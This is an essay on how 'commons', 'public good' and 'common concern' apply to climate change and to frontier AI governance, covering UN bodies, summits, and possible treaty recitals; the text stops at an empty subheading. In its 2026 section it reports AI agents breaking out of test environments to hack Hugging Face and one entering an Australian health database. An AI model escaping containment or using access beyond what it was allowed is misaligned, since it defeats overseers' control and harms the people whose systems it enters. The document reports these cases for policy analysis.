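A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else. The EU's carbon border charge is one response to this problem. Economists explain the problem with the terms "commons" and "public good", which official texts often use as if they meant much the same as "common concern". "Commons" describes where something lies or how people use it up, and "public good" explains why nobody supplies enough of something. "Common concern" is about whose business something is in law, and does not explain the problem.

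### Rivalry and excludability

A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others. It is excludable if someone can keep others from using it. A loaf of bread is both rival and excludable, while a public good is neither. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett gives the example of star-gazing. Someone who watches a meteor shower takes nothing from the neighbours and cannot stop them from watching.

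Economists call fish in the open sea a commons because it is hard to keep boats away, and a fish that one boat catches is gone for the others. Barrett adds that a government can sometimes close a fishery by requiring licences, whereas no licence would work for a meteor shower.

The climate can be described as both a commons and a public good. Suppose the world can emit another 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide before it passes some agreed limit on warming. A country that emits 10 billion tonnes leaves 490 billion for everyone, so the remaining room for emissions is a commons. A stable climate is a public good, because Fiji's enjoyment of it takes nothing from Norway and neither can shut the other out. Countries overuse the commons and undersupply the public good through the same failure to cut emissions.

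Cottier and colleagues complain that people often confuse public goods with common concern. They object that nobody consumes the climate, and argue that it is a condition of life and only action to protect it is a public good. Governments do supply emission cuts and not weather. But the objection to "consumption" is mostly about the word, since people who watch meteors do not consume them in the ordinary sense either.

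Some definitions blur the line between a commons and a public good. *How to Improve the Provision of Global Public Goods* counts a good as potentially public if its benefits are non-excludable, non-rival "or both", which would include open-access fish stocks, even though they are rival.

Lawyers usually use "global commons" to mean areas or resources outside any state's jurisdiction, which differs from the economic meaning. *The Global Commons and Common Interests* (2021) lists the deep seabed, the high seas, the atmosphere, the Moon and outer space, and Antarctica. Garcia (2021), in *Global commons law*, treats the climate system as part of the atmosphere. The atmosphere fits the legal definition awkwardly because air moves through states' sovereign airspace. A lake that lies entirely within one country can be a commons in the economic sense, because villagers can overfish it, but not in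 the legal sense. The Moon is a commons in the legal sense, although hardly anyone is using it up.

### Ten countries and one cut each

Suppose that each of ten countries can spend 4 on an emissions cut that is worth 1 to every country, including itself. Each cut is worth 10 to the world. But a country that acts alone spends 4 and gets 1 back, a net loss of 3. If all ten act, each spends 4 and gets 10 back, a net gain of 6.

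| Countries that cut | Result for each that cuts | Result for each that does not | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 54 |
| 10 | 6 | – | 60 |

A country is better off by 3 if it does not cut emissions, whatever the others do. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma, and Barrett (1999) applied it to both international public goods and commons problems.

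The countries could agree to all stop cutting emissions if anyone cheats. This threat can work between two countries, but it is hard to believe among ten. If one country drops out, the other nine still gain 5 each by continuing and would gain nothing by stopping. Barrett points out that, in general, a severe punishment also hurts the countries that impose it, so the cheat may not expect them to go through with it. He notes that other countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol after the United States declined to ratify it.

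In this example, an agreement that relies only on the threat to stop would shrink to five countries. A member of a group of six gains 2, but it can gain 5 by leaving, because the remaining five still benefit from continuing and will do so. A member of a group of five no longer benefits from leaving. The remaining four would only break even, and if they then gave up, the country that left would lose its own gain of 1. The group of five produces a total gain of 30, half of what all ten countries could gain by acting together.

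These numbers stay the same if the ten countries declare the climate their common concern, but a penalty would change them. A country that leaves the full group gains 9 instead of 6, so a penalty of more than 3 would keep it in if the others were willing to impose it. Governments use taxes to make people pay for national defence even if they would rather not, but the UN cannot tax anyone. In Cottier and Ahmad, Cottier accepts that calling climate change a common concern did not solve the collective action problem, so he wants to add a duty to put pressure on other states.

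Cottier and colleagues point out that low-lying islands are highly vulnerable to warming, while some countries at high latitudes may even benefit from it. A "public good" is therefore not necessarily good for everyone. But such differences can make cooperation easier, because the countries that gain most can pay the others. After governments amended the Montreal Protocol in 1990, developing countries received compensation for the extra cost of giving up ozone-destroying chemicals, and faced trade restrictions if they did not join.

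### Total effort, weakest link and single best effort

The ten-country example assumes that every cut counts equally. This is true of greenhouse gases but not of all public goods. Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, distinguishes between goods that depend on the combined effort of all states, those that depend on the states that contribute least, and those that depend on a single best effort.

Limiting climate change depends on countries' total effort, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. The main difficulty is getting countries to join an agreement and keep to it. Unilateral cuts may also lead other countries to do less, or cause carbon leakage. Barrett thought the Kyoto Protocol, with its emission limits, relied too heavily on enforcement. He suggested agreements on new technologies instead, because countries may find it in their own interest to adopt a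 technology once enough others have.

Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link. As long as smallpox survived in one country, the others had to keep vaccinating. According to figures Barrett cites, the international campaign cost about $100 million over roughly ten years, and eradication was worth $1.35 billion a year. At a 3% discount rate, that annual benefit, continuing forever, is worth $45 billion today ($1.35 billion divided by 0.03), or about 459 times the $98 million in international assistance.

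Sanctions would have been a poor way to eradicate smallpox. Once every other country had eliminated the disease, the last one would have a strong reason to do the same, because it could then stop vaccinating too. Some poor countries lacked the means, so they needed money and coordination. A treaty among most countries would not have been enough, since one country's failure would have let the virus survive. The campaign nearly failed, and a break in Sudan's civil war may have been essential to its success.

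A discovery that all countries can share needs only a single best effort. Researchers in the United States developed both polio vaccines with money from a private charity, the March of Dimes, and countries around the world use them. Other countries' free-riding did no harm, because nobody needed to discover the same vaccines again. A problem arises when no rich country expects to gain enough to pay for the research. Barrett cites an estimate that only 10% of global research funds went to the 90% of the disease burden that falls on the world's poorest people. The remedy is to fund research on such diseases through aid or a joint budget, like the one European governments set up for particle physics at CERN.

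Governments therefore cannot decide what to do from the label "public good" alone, whether they apply it to a stable climate or to AI safety. One problem can involve several types of public good. Unlike cutting emissions, inventing a cheaper battery does not take everyone's effort, which is part of the appeal of Barrett's emphasis on technology.

### What the terms leave out

Day (2024), in *How the 2024 Summit of the Future Can Advance a "Planetary Commons" Approach*, a United Nations University policy brief, criticises the legal concept of "global commons" for covering the atmosphere but not the power stations that pollute it. Factories, farms and cities do much of the damage, and they lie inside states' borders, as do most forests. Day adds that the treaties on global commons mainly stop one state from taking more than others, and do less to make the resource last.

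The economists' sense of a commons includes resources inside national borders, but its best-known success stories are local. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that remote villages in the Swiss Alps had managed shared resources sustainably under informal rules. The villagers knew one another and could easily spot free-riders. Cottier and colleagues doubt that this would work for the planet, partly because governments don't have such close ties. They also point out that the villages could send away people they could not feed, who worked as mercenaries or labourers and sent money home, whereas the world as a whole has nowhere to send people.

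Calling something a public good does not create a legal duty to provide it. Early warning of an epidemic is a clear example of a global public good, and economists can explain why a government might withhold it, but withholding it is a breach only if a legal rule requires the warning. Chinese authorities broke no rule of the International Health Regulations when they kept the outbreak of SARS secret. According to Barrett, the regulations then required governments to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. Governments have since revised them.

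Common concern has the opposite weakness. It gives other states a reason to ask what a government is doing about its emissions, but it does not explain why that government would rather wait for others to act. It also does not distinguish problems that one rich country could solve alone from those that a single poor country could prolong.

### How official texts mix the terms

*Our Common Agenda* (2021), UN Secretary-General António Guterres's report on his plans for international cooperation, describes global commons and global public goods as "twin concepts" that "lack agreed definitions". Guterres lists the high seas, the atmosphere, Antarctica and outer space as the conventional commons beyond national jurisdiction. He also calls "our climate, our environment and our planet" critical global commons, a broader category that includes every forest and coal mine within national borders.

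Guterres also mixes the language of concern with that of public goods when he introduces "areas of international concern that could be considered as global public goods". These areas include public health, the world economy, peace, a healthy planet and outer space, which he has just listed as a commons. Under the heading "Reclaiming the digital commons", he describes the internet as a global public good.

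Much of this is harmless in a document that asks governments to cooperate on many issues, but one definition could mislead them. Guterres describes global public goods as things that no state can adequately provide by acting alone. This excludes the polio vaccine and every other good that a single best effort can provide. A government that relied on this definition might wait for a negotiation when it could pay for the research itself.

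Others combine the terms too. Stavins, an American economist, calls climate change a "global commons problem" but explains it with the standard public-good argument that a country's own benefit from acting is smaller than its cost. SDSN's *Global Commons Stewardship Index 2021* scores countries on their effects on the global commons within their own borders and through trade. The International Court of Justice drew on both the common interest of states and the idea of global environmental commons in paragraph 440 of its 2025 climate opinion.

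### Why governments object

Governments argued over the word "commons" in Berlin in April 2014, when they approved a summary of the IPCC's report on cutting emissions. The draft described climate change as a global commons problem. According to IISD's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), the United States warned that people might interpret the concept differently. Tanzania, Canada, South Sudan and France joined it in suggesting wording without the term. In a smaller group, some countries said the term might carry unintended connotations in international law.

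Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Malaysia and Bolivia had a different worry and wanted any mention of global commons to address responsibilities as well. They preferred an earlier draft on "defining and allocating rights and responsibilities with respect to the atmosphere". The fear of legal connotations had some basis, because allocating the atmosphere would go well beyond describing it.

The agreed text calls climate change a "collective action problem at the global scale". A footnote explains that social scientists call this a global commons problem, and that the expression "has no specific implications for legal arrangements" or for how countries share the effort. Governments accepted the economic description but wanted written assurance that it had no legal consequences. The International Law Commission later gave a similar assurance about common concern.

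The fear for sovereignty is a little odd, because the traditional list of global commons protects it. Day observes that if only a few areas lie beyond national jurisdiction, states may by implication do as they like everywhere else. The threat comes from wider definitions, such as the "planetary commons" proposed by a group of scientists led by Johan Rockström. These are defined by what keeps the Earth stable, wherever it lies. They would include the Amazon rainforest, and international rules would have to limit what Brazil does there. Day expects governments to resist, as they did when France promoted a Global Pact for the Environment in 2017. He also reports that parts of the developing world see such language as an attempt by rich countries to limit their growth.

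Day gets round this by describing the Amazon as a global public good. Telling Brazil not to cut down trees is a "non-starter", but other countries could pay into a trust fund to conserve the forest from which they benefit. Brazil itself asked for something close to this in the 1990 biodiversity talks, and it leaves the forest under Brazilian control. But a country that pays nothing into the fund benefits from the forest as much as one that pays, so each government again has a reason to leave the cost to the others.

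## How governments and experts have described the risks of advanced AI

Governments have made many statements about AI since 2023, at the UN and at a series of summits. A limited search of treaties, UN resolutions, summit declarations and government statements, in English and Chinese, found none that calls AI or its risks a "common concern" of humankind. Some official may still have used the phrase, but it is clearly not part of the usual vocabulary. The nearest official wording is a Chinese description of AI governance as "a common task". Scientists have preferred to call AI safety a "global public good", a term from economics.

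The biodiversity convention treats conservation as a common concern, but not the biological resources themselves. Texts on AI differ in whether they treat its benefits, its risks, its governance or the science about it as shared, and different commitments follow from each.

### The Bletchley summit and two resolutions

Britain held the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit focused on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The South China Morning Post's *Rare UN consensus on AI a good start* reports that 28 countries, including China, and the European Union signed the summit's declaration. The declaration describes many of the risks as inherently international, and therefore best addressed through cooperation. This is close to the reasoning behind the climate recitals, but the declaration is political and does not bind its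 signatories. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reports that the Chinese delegation also asked for developing countries to have a larger role in governing AI.

In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*. The United States drafted it, more than 120 countries co-sponsored it, and it passed without a vote (Mishra 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). The resolution is largely about AI's benefits. The Assembly wanted AI to serve sustainable development for all and treated safety as a condition for that.

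China sponsored the second resolution, which the Assembly adopted that July with American support. It urges wealthy countries to close the gap with poorer ones, so that all have equal opportunities to use AI (ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*). This resembles the benefit-sharing side of common heritage, except that nobody claimed AI itself as belonging to mankind. China and the United States each let the other's resolution pass, which was probably easier because a General Assembly resolution could not limit what either of them built.

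### China's "common task"

In October 2023, President Xi Jinping announced China's main statement on the subject, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative*. It describes AI governance as "a common task faced by all countries in the world" that "bears on the future of humanity". A drafter could turn this into a common concern recital with very few changes.

But the sentence applies "common task" to governance. The initiative mentions AI's "unpredictable risks" separately, without calling them common. The Chinese phrase for "common task", *gongtong keti*, can also mean a shared question, and it differs from the phrase for "common concern" in the Chinese version of the climate convention. China (2025) repeated the passage unchanged in a submission to a UN commission on science and technology, so the wording seems to be settled policy.

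The common task in the Chinese initiative leads mostly to dialogue, information exchange and technical cooperation, along with a strong statement on sovereignty. According to the initiative's Chinese text, anyone who supplies AI products to another country should respect its sovereignty and obey its laws, and nobody should use a lead in AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. The 1992 conventions also pair common concern with sovereignty, but their version protects the state that owns the forest or the coal. The Chinese version mainly protects countries that use foreign AI against the countries and companies that make it. Neither version would support a government that wanted to inspect a foreign laboratory.

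Chinese officials have also used other phrases. China's delegation told the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons that AI's development was a major opportunity and a major challenge for the whole world, in *中国代表团在禁化武组织第107届执理会第10项议题“新兴技术”下的发言* (2024). The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) calls for "global cooperation and a collective effort". In June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador connected the responsible military use of AI with "the common security of humanity", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Each statement describes something different as global or common, which suggests that these are diplomatic phrases rather than a legal concept.

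China issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025 and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. An expert report for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based body, lists both. The report describes building a global framework for AI safety as a task "that humankind must face together" and calls for the UN to be at the centre of that framework.

### The UN's advisory body, panel and dialogue

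UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in October 2023, with members serving in a personal capacity. In their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), they considered the need for global governance "irrefutable" because the minerals and data behind AI come from all over the world, companies deploy general-purpose systems across borders, and the harm from bad decisions is likely to cross borders. They also thought that nobody understood AI's inner workings well enough to control its outputs fully.

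That is an argument for treating AI's risks as a concern for everyone, but the advisory body did not give the risks a legal name. It used the phrase "a global public good" more narrowly, for pooling scientific knowledge about AI. It also wrote that a policy dialogue "does not mean global governance of all aspects of AI", and it wanted states to report serious AI incidents there voluntarily.

The advisory body also looked at which countries had joined seven initiatives outside the UN, including the declarations from Bletchley and from the next summit, in Seoul. Seven countries, all of them rich, had joined all seven initiatives, and 118 countries had joined none. Most governments therefore did not help write these texts, even though the texts may describe AI as a matter for all humanity.

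| Text | What is shared | By whom | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese initiative, 2023 | The governance of AI | All countries | Dialogue, exchange of information, respect for sovereignty |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Many of AI's risks | The countries they may reach | Cooperation among the signatories |
| American-led resolution, March 2024 | The benefits of safe AI | Everyone, through sustainable development | Non-binding encouragement |
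| Chinese-led resolution, July 2024 | Access to AI | Rich and poor countries equally | Rich countries should help to close the gap |
| *Governing AI for Humanity*, 2024 | Scientific knowledge about AI | All states | A scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue |

In 2025 the General Assembly accepted the advisory body's two main proposals by consensus, creating an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The advisory body had taken the IPCC as one of its models for the panel. When the Assembly endorsed the IPCC in 1988, it called climate change a common concern in the same resolution, but it created the AI panel without using that phrase.

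The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that the panel presented a preliminary assessment there and warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities.

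The scholars looked for common themes in the governments' statements and found that universal access to the technology recurred most. Human rights were not a shared theme. The EU, Australia and Uruguay invoked them, but the statement of the Group of 77 and China did not mention them, nor did Japan's or Türkiye's. Many participants wanted some coordination of rules but said very little about which forum should keep AI from becoming a danger to peace. This suggests that governments agree more easily that AI's benefits should be shared than that its risks are shared. The dialogue is due to meet again in New York in May 2027.

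### The Venice statement

Scientists have been more direct about the risks. Leading Chinese and Western researchers, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, produced a statement that Gardels reproduces at length in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The scientists wrote that loss of human control over AI, or its malicious use, could be catastrophic "for all of humanity", and that the global nature of the risks "makes it necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good".

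The first of these statements would fit a common concern clause very well, because it describes a grave and possibly irreversible threat to everyone that no state can remove alone. Soltau lists nearly the same characteristics for common concern. The second statement does not quite follow from the first, since a risk can be global without its remedy being a public good in the economists' sense.

The scientists made three recommendations:

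- **Emergency preparedness.** States would set up an international body to bring their AI safety authorities together. It would make sure that each state adopted a minimum of precautions, such as registering models and fixing "tripwires". States could eventually enforce common standards by making access to their markets depend on compliance.
- **Safety assurance.** Developers would have to show their own governments that a system will not cross agreed red lines, for example by copying itself without permission or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. For the more capable systems they would submit a safety case, a reasoned argument that the design makes harm unlikely.
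- **Research.** Independent funds would pay for work on AI safety and on ways for states to verify one another's claims. They would eventually grow to the equivalent of a third of spending on AI research and development.

Only the research funds are a standard remedy for an undersupplied public good. The other proposals would regulate the few companies and countries that build frontier AI, and the one on market access resembles the shrimp ban and the carbon border charge. "Public good" therefore describes what the scientists wanted rather poorly, although it may have been the term that Chinese and Western researchers could most easily agree to sign. A Chinese report presented in Shanghai two months earlier had already called AI safety a global public good.

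Other expert texts use similar language about different subjects. *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which 21 researchers signed during the same month's UN meetings, is about the need for "a shared global understanding" of what AI can do. A March 2026 declaration on the website of The Elders, a group of former leaders, treats the question of who gains from AI and who is harmed as a shared global challenge.

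### Which parts of AI safety are public goods

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, considers whether AI safety fits the label in its title. The report was a collaboration between the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and the Carnegie Endowment, and its co-authors do not all endorse every point. Most usefully, it separates the good itself, a world in which AI systems are safe and reliable, from the tools that help produce it. The good can be public even if many of the tools are not.

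| Element | Does it qualify? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk of an AI catastrophe | Yes | Everyone enjoys it, and one country's safety takes nothing from another's |
| Published safety research, incident procedures | Largely | Others can copy them at no loss, though a company can hold them back for a time |
| Safety methods that also make AI more capable | Doubtful | States and companies have reasons to keep them secret |
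| Computing power, money and specialists | No | What one laboratory uses, another cannot |
| Advanced AI itself | Doubtful | Governments can withhold it, for example through export controls |

Most of the difficulty is in the third row. If a laboratory finds a way to read a model's plans from its internal workings and publishes the method, every developer can check its models for dangerous plans, but a competitor may also use the method to find out why its own model performs badly and build a stronger one. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". A government that worries more about its rivals than about accidents may prefer not to share such a method with other countries.

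They try to separate shareable work from the rest. The shareable work includes tools that detect harmful content, testing protocols, incident procedures, auditing tools and shutdown mechanisms. The rest includes technical alignment research, which tries to make systems pursue the goals people intend, and methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. This division is not very stable. They give interpretability research, the kind in the example above, as a case of entanglement, but their conclusions list interpretability tools among the work that can be credibly separated from capability. Evaluation methods also appear in both categories. Government negotiators are unlikely to classify these methods consistently if researchers who have studied the question cannot.

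#### Weakest links with the wrong incentive

The report also applies the distinction between total effort, weakest link and single best effort to AI safety, and finds examples of all three. Common testing standards need broad participation, because developers could otherwise move to countries with lighter rules. A mathematical method for proving that a system is safe would need to be discovered only once. Every country where AI is developed needs basic precautions, because unsafe development anywhere might harm everyone.

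That last type resembles disease control, but the incentives are worse. The last country with smallpox had its own reason to eliminate it, whereas the last laboratory to adopt a costly safety measure has a reason to hold out, since it saves time and money while its competitors slow down. Blomquist and colleagues describe the same problem between states as a prisoner's dilemma. They note that a great power might pay for safety out of self-interest, whatever others did, but that powers acting separately may also end up racing one another.

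#### Objections to the label

Blomquist and colleagues themselves raise several objections to the label. Their main worry is that if safety is a good that the whole world must provide, AI developers can more easily shift responsibility to everyone else. Only a small number of companies and states build frontier AI, so it is now fairly clear who ought to make it safe. Companies might also spend less on safety research if others expected them to give away the results.

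Developing countries have a different reason for suspicion. They may see safety requirements, written by countries that already have AI, as a restraint on their own use of it, much as they saw emission limits in the climate talks. According to the report, the climate convention answered this concern with common but differentiated responsibilities. The report also cites critics who think that talking about public goods reduces a question of power and rights to one of market failure.

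The point about responsibility is a good objection to using the label alone. Every country contributes to the harm from emissions, and the question is how much each should cut, but most countries contribute nothing to the danger from frontier AI and can do little about it except put pressure on those that do. "Global public good" explains why too little safety research gets done, but how much of that research a country like Bolivia should do is not the main question. Blomquist and colleagues therefore recommend matching the remedy to the component, with national rules where a single state or company can do the job and international agreements only where it cannot.

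### The American refusal and the events of 2026

The United States has opposed placing AI under any international authority. It and Britain declined to sign the final statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. That September, a day before the UN launched the Global Dialogue, the United States spoke against global AI governance in the Security Council (CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that his government "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to impose such governance. He argued that the UN was the wrong venue and that countries should keep control of their own AI policies, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. China took the opposite view. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025)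 called the new UN bodies "a significant step forward in global AI governance".

The American position is stronger than its tone suggests. Nearly 200 governments seldom agree on anything demanding, and the Geneva statements show how far apart they are on AI. A country that builds frontier systems could reasonably fear that others would use a UN process to slow it down or obtain its technology. But these objections to the venue do not address the risk. If an accident in one country can harm people in another, national control leaves the second country with no say in how that risk is managed.

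Such accidents became much less hypothetical in 2026. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) says the UN panel described how autonomous agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. In that month's General Assembly debate, 128 of 194 speakers raised AI, up from five delegations four years earlier. Guterres had just named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and growing inequality.

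France used its presidency of the Security Council to call a meeting on 23 September, the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio, by then co-chair of the UN panel, spoke of a danger that "none can contain alone" (The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026)). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman and Amodei, who both head American companies, wanted more from other governments than the US government did.

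Kratsios warned the same meeting that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and would "encourage it, not rein it in" (Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)).

Three days after the Council meeting, however, the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, with talks on risks and benefits planned for November. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit that led to the announcement produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the channel might keep problems from escalating. In the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House uses "Super Intelligence",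 Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government uses "AI".

The agreement is a real change because Washington and its main rival accepted that AI incidents need a procedure. It still falls far short of common concern, because it covers only the risks that the two powers see in each other's AI, or in AI that might set them against each other. Australia is not included, although the agent that entered its database came from an American company.

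Guterres returned to the Security Council on 24 November. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common baselines for frontier AI, common ways to evaluate and verify its risks, and a multilateral framework for managing them under independent oversight. He called for a legally binding instrument only on lethal autonomous weapons.

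## What a common concern clause for frontier AI would do

No government seems to have proposed calling frontier AI, its safety or its risks a common concern of humankind. Lawyers and research institutes have outlined several AI treaties. None of the outlines relies on the phrase, but they contain duties without which the phrase would have little effect.

### The nearest proposals

Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, recommend a framework convention on AI. They fear that states may otherwise conclude two rival treaties, one with light safety rules among the United States and its allies, and one led by China with strict rules and a promise to share AI's benefits. A framework convention could bring in both camps because its first commitments would be vague, leaving the details to later protocols.

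The danger is that the protocols come late. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force 11 years after the climate convention did, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after. The Cartagena and Nagoya protocols to the biodiversity convention took 10 and 21 years. The Montreal Protocol to the ozone convention took only four months. Of the three conventions, only the ozone convention lacks a common concern recital. This does not prove that the phrase causes delay, but including it did not bring quick protocols either.

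Villalobos and Maas therefore want a hybrid. Where states already agree, the convention would contain detailed rules from the start, such as a ban on highly advanced systems that might pursue goals their makers did not intend. An international institution would begin verifying compliance immediately. The convention would also list protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates, and it could make market access depend on meeting its standards.

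Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, outline both a convention and a first protocol on public safety. They write of AI "on behalf of all humanity" and of "shared concern", but never of a common concern of humankind. Their central duty is that no state may allow the development or use of a system that poses an "unacceptable risk to global public safety" anywhere under its effective control, unless the international community authorises it. The protocol would sort AI systems by risk:

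- If the risk is negligible, each country makes its own rules.
- If it is manageable, developers and users need a licence that meets common standards.
- If it is tolerable, only a joint international laboratory may build and run the system.
- If it is unacceptable, nobody may build the system until better safety methods exist.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that two existing rules already oblige states to regulate AI, without any new treaty. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible damage. Under the human right to life, a state must protect people from foreseeable threats, including those from private companies. Druzin et al. argue that these rules together require states to assess the risk of an AI catastrophe, license and supervise developers, and cooperate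 with one another. Their legal argument does not use common concern either.

The argument is attractive but goes further than the case law. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers disagree about what precaution requires, and a WTO panel noted in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised it as a general principle. Druzin and colleagues also cite a complaint by Torres Strait islanders against Australia to show that a threat to life need not be imminent, since the UN Human Rights Committee considered sea-level rise 10 to 15 years away. But the committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. A government accused of neglecting AI risk would surely argue that it, too, still had time.

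### Three possible recitals

The drafter of a common concern clause for frontier AI would first have to decide what the common concern is. Earlier treaties have applied the phrase to a thing itself, to the work of protecting something, and to damage.

| What "is a common concern of humankind" | Closest precedent | What it covers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Frontier AI" | Crop genetic resources in the plant treaty | The systems, with their benefits, risks and military uses | Sounds like a claim on the technology |
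| "The safety of frontier AI" | Conservation in the biodiversity convention | Testing, security, safety research and supervision | "Safety" has no agreed limits |
| "The risk of catastrophic harm from frontier AI" | Climate change and its adverse effects | Only the gravest dangers, whatever their source | Someone must define "catastrophic" |

Countries without AI companies would gain most from a recital naming frontier AI itself as a common concern. They could cite it to ask for access to the systems, similar to the access to a shared pool of seeds under the plant treaty, which also invokes common concern. For that reason, the United States would probably reject the recital as a claim on its companies' property. China, whose own initiative on AI governance emphasises sovereignty, might not want to give foreigners a reason to ask about its laboratories. The wording would also date quickly,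 because a system at the frontier today may be ordinary in two years without having become any safer.

A recital on safety would be easier to accept, at least for the governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration, but they might disagree about what it means. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so a government could read the Chinese text as including protection of the state against unwelcome political content. The wording would also face two objections to the "global public good" label, that some safety methods are too useful to competitors to share and that companies could leave the work to others.

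The recital on catastrophic risk is the best of the three. It makes no claim on anyone's models or chips and does not require governments to agree about jobs, copyright or political speech. It would probably not cover smaller incidents, such as an AI agent's intrusion into Australia's health statistics in 2026, unless they indicated a more serious risk.

Several Western governments could accept a common concern clause. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the leaders of Norway, Finland, Canada and France were pressing for global controls. Norway's prime minister and Finland's president had published a two-page paper suggesting a global supervisory regime. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints.

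The United States and China are harder to predict. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), worries about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting, so neither government dismisses the danger. But President Trump opposes global control of AI, and his officials might accept a common concern clause in a joint statement with Beijing but refuse it in a UN treaty.

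In 1988, negotiators changed the "severe" consequences of climate change to "potentially severe", and they would probably want a similar qualifier in an AI clause. The 1992 preambles reaffirm state sovereignty, and an AI preamble would almost certainly do so too. Developing countries would want a recital on sharing AI's benefits in return for their agreement.

### A company trains a dangerous system under weak rules

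Suppose country A lets a company train an AI system that, according to the company's own tests, can plan and carry out attacks on power grids. A's only rule is that the company's board must review the results. No attack has happened yet. Country B has no frontier AI company, but its power grid could be attacked, so it wants A to stop the training or at least have it inspected.

A's rule is realistic. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of the largest American AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. In a critical commentary, *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) reports that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority would receive reports or impose sanctions.

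| What B can rely on | What B could demand | Where the demand is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Neither a recital nor an AI treaty | Information, consultation and reasonable care from A; compensation if A's failure causes damage | B must show that general rules cover this danger, and find a court |
| The recital alone | The same, with a better answer when A calls the matter internal | A has no new duty to breach |
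| The recital and treaty duties | A proper licence, the test results, cooperation with verification, and a halt if the risk is unacceptable | A must have joined, and the treaty must provide a way to decide disputes |

#### With neither

B would have to start from a state's duty not to let activities on its territory harm other states, and from the general duty to cooperate. A 2001 case gives some support for invoking these duties before any damage occurs. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered Ireland's complaint about a British nuclear fuel plant and held that "prudence and caution" required the two governments to exchange information about its risks. B could ask A for the company's test results on similar grounds. But both governments in that case were parties to the Law of the Sea Convention and the danger was pollution of the sea between them, and A would reply that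 neither is true here.

Human rights law might help B's citizens more than B itself. Druzin and colleagues rely on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which held in 2017 that a state can be responsible when activities under its control cause environmental harm to people abroad. In 2024, however, the European Court of Human Rights held that the emissions of 32 other states did not bring young people in Portugal within those states' jurisdiction. Even if B has a respectable argument, it may have no court to hear it, because neither the United States nor China, where companies build most frontier AI, accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

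#### With the recital alone

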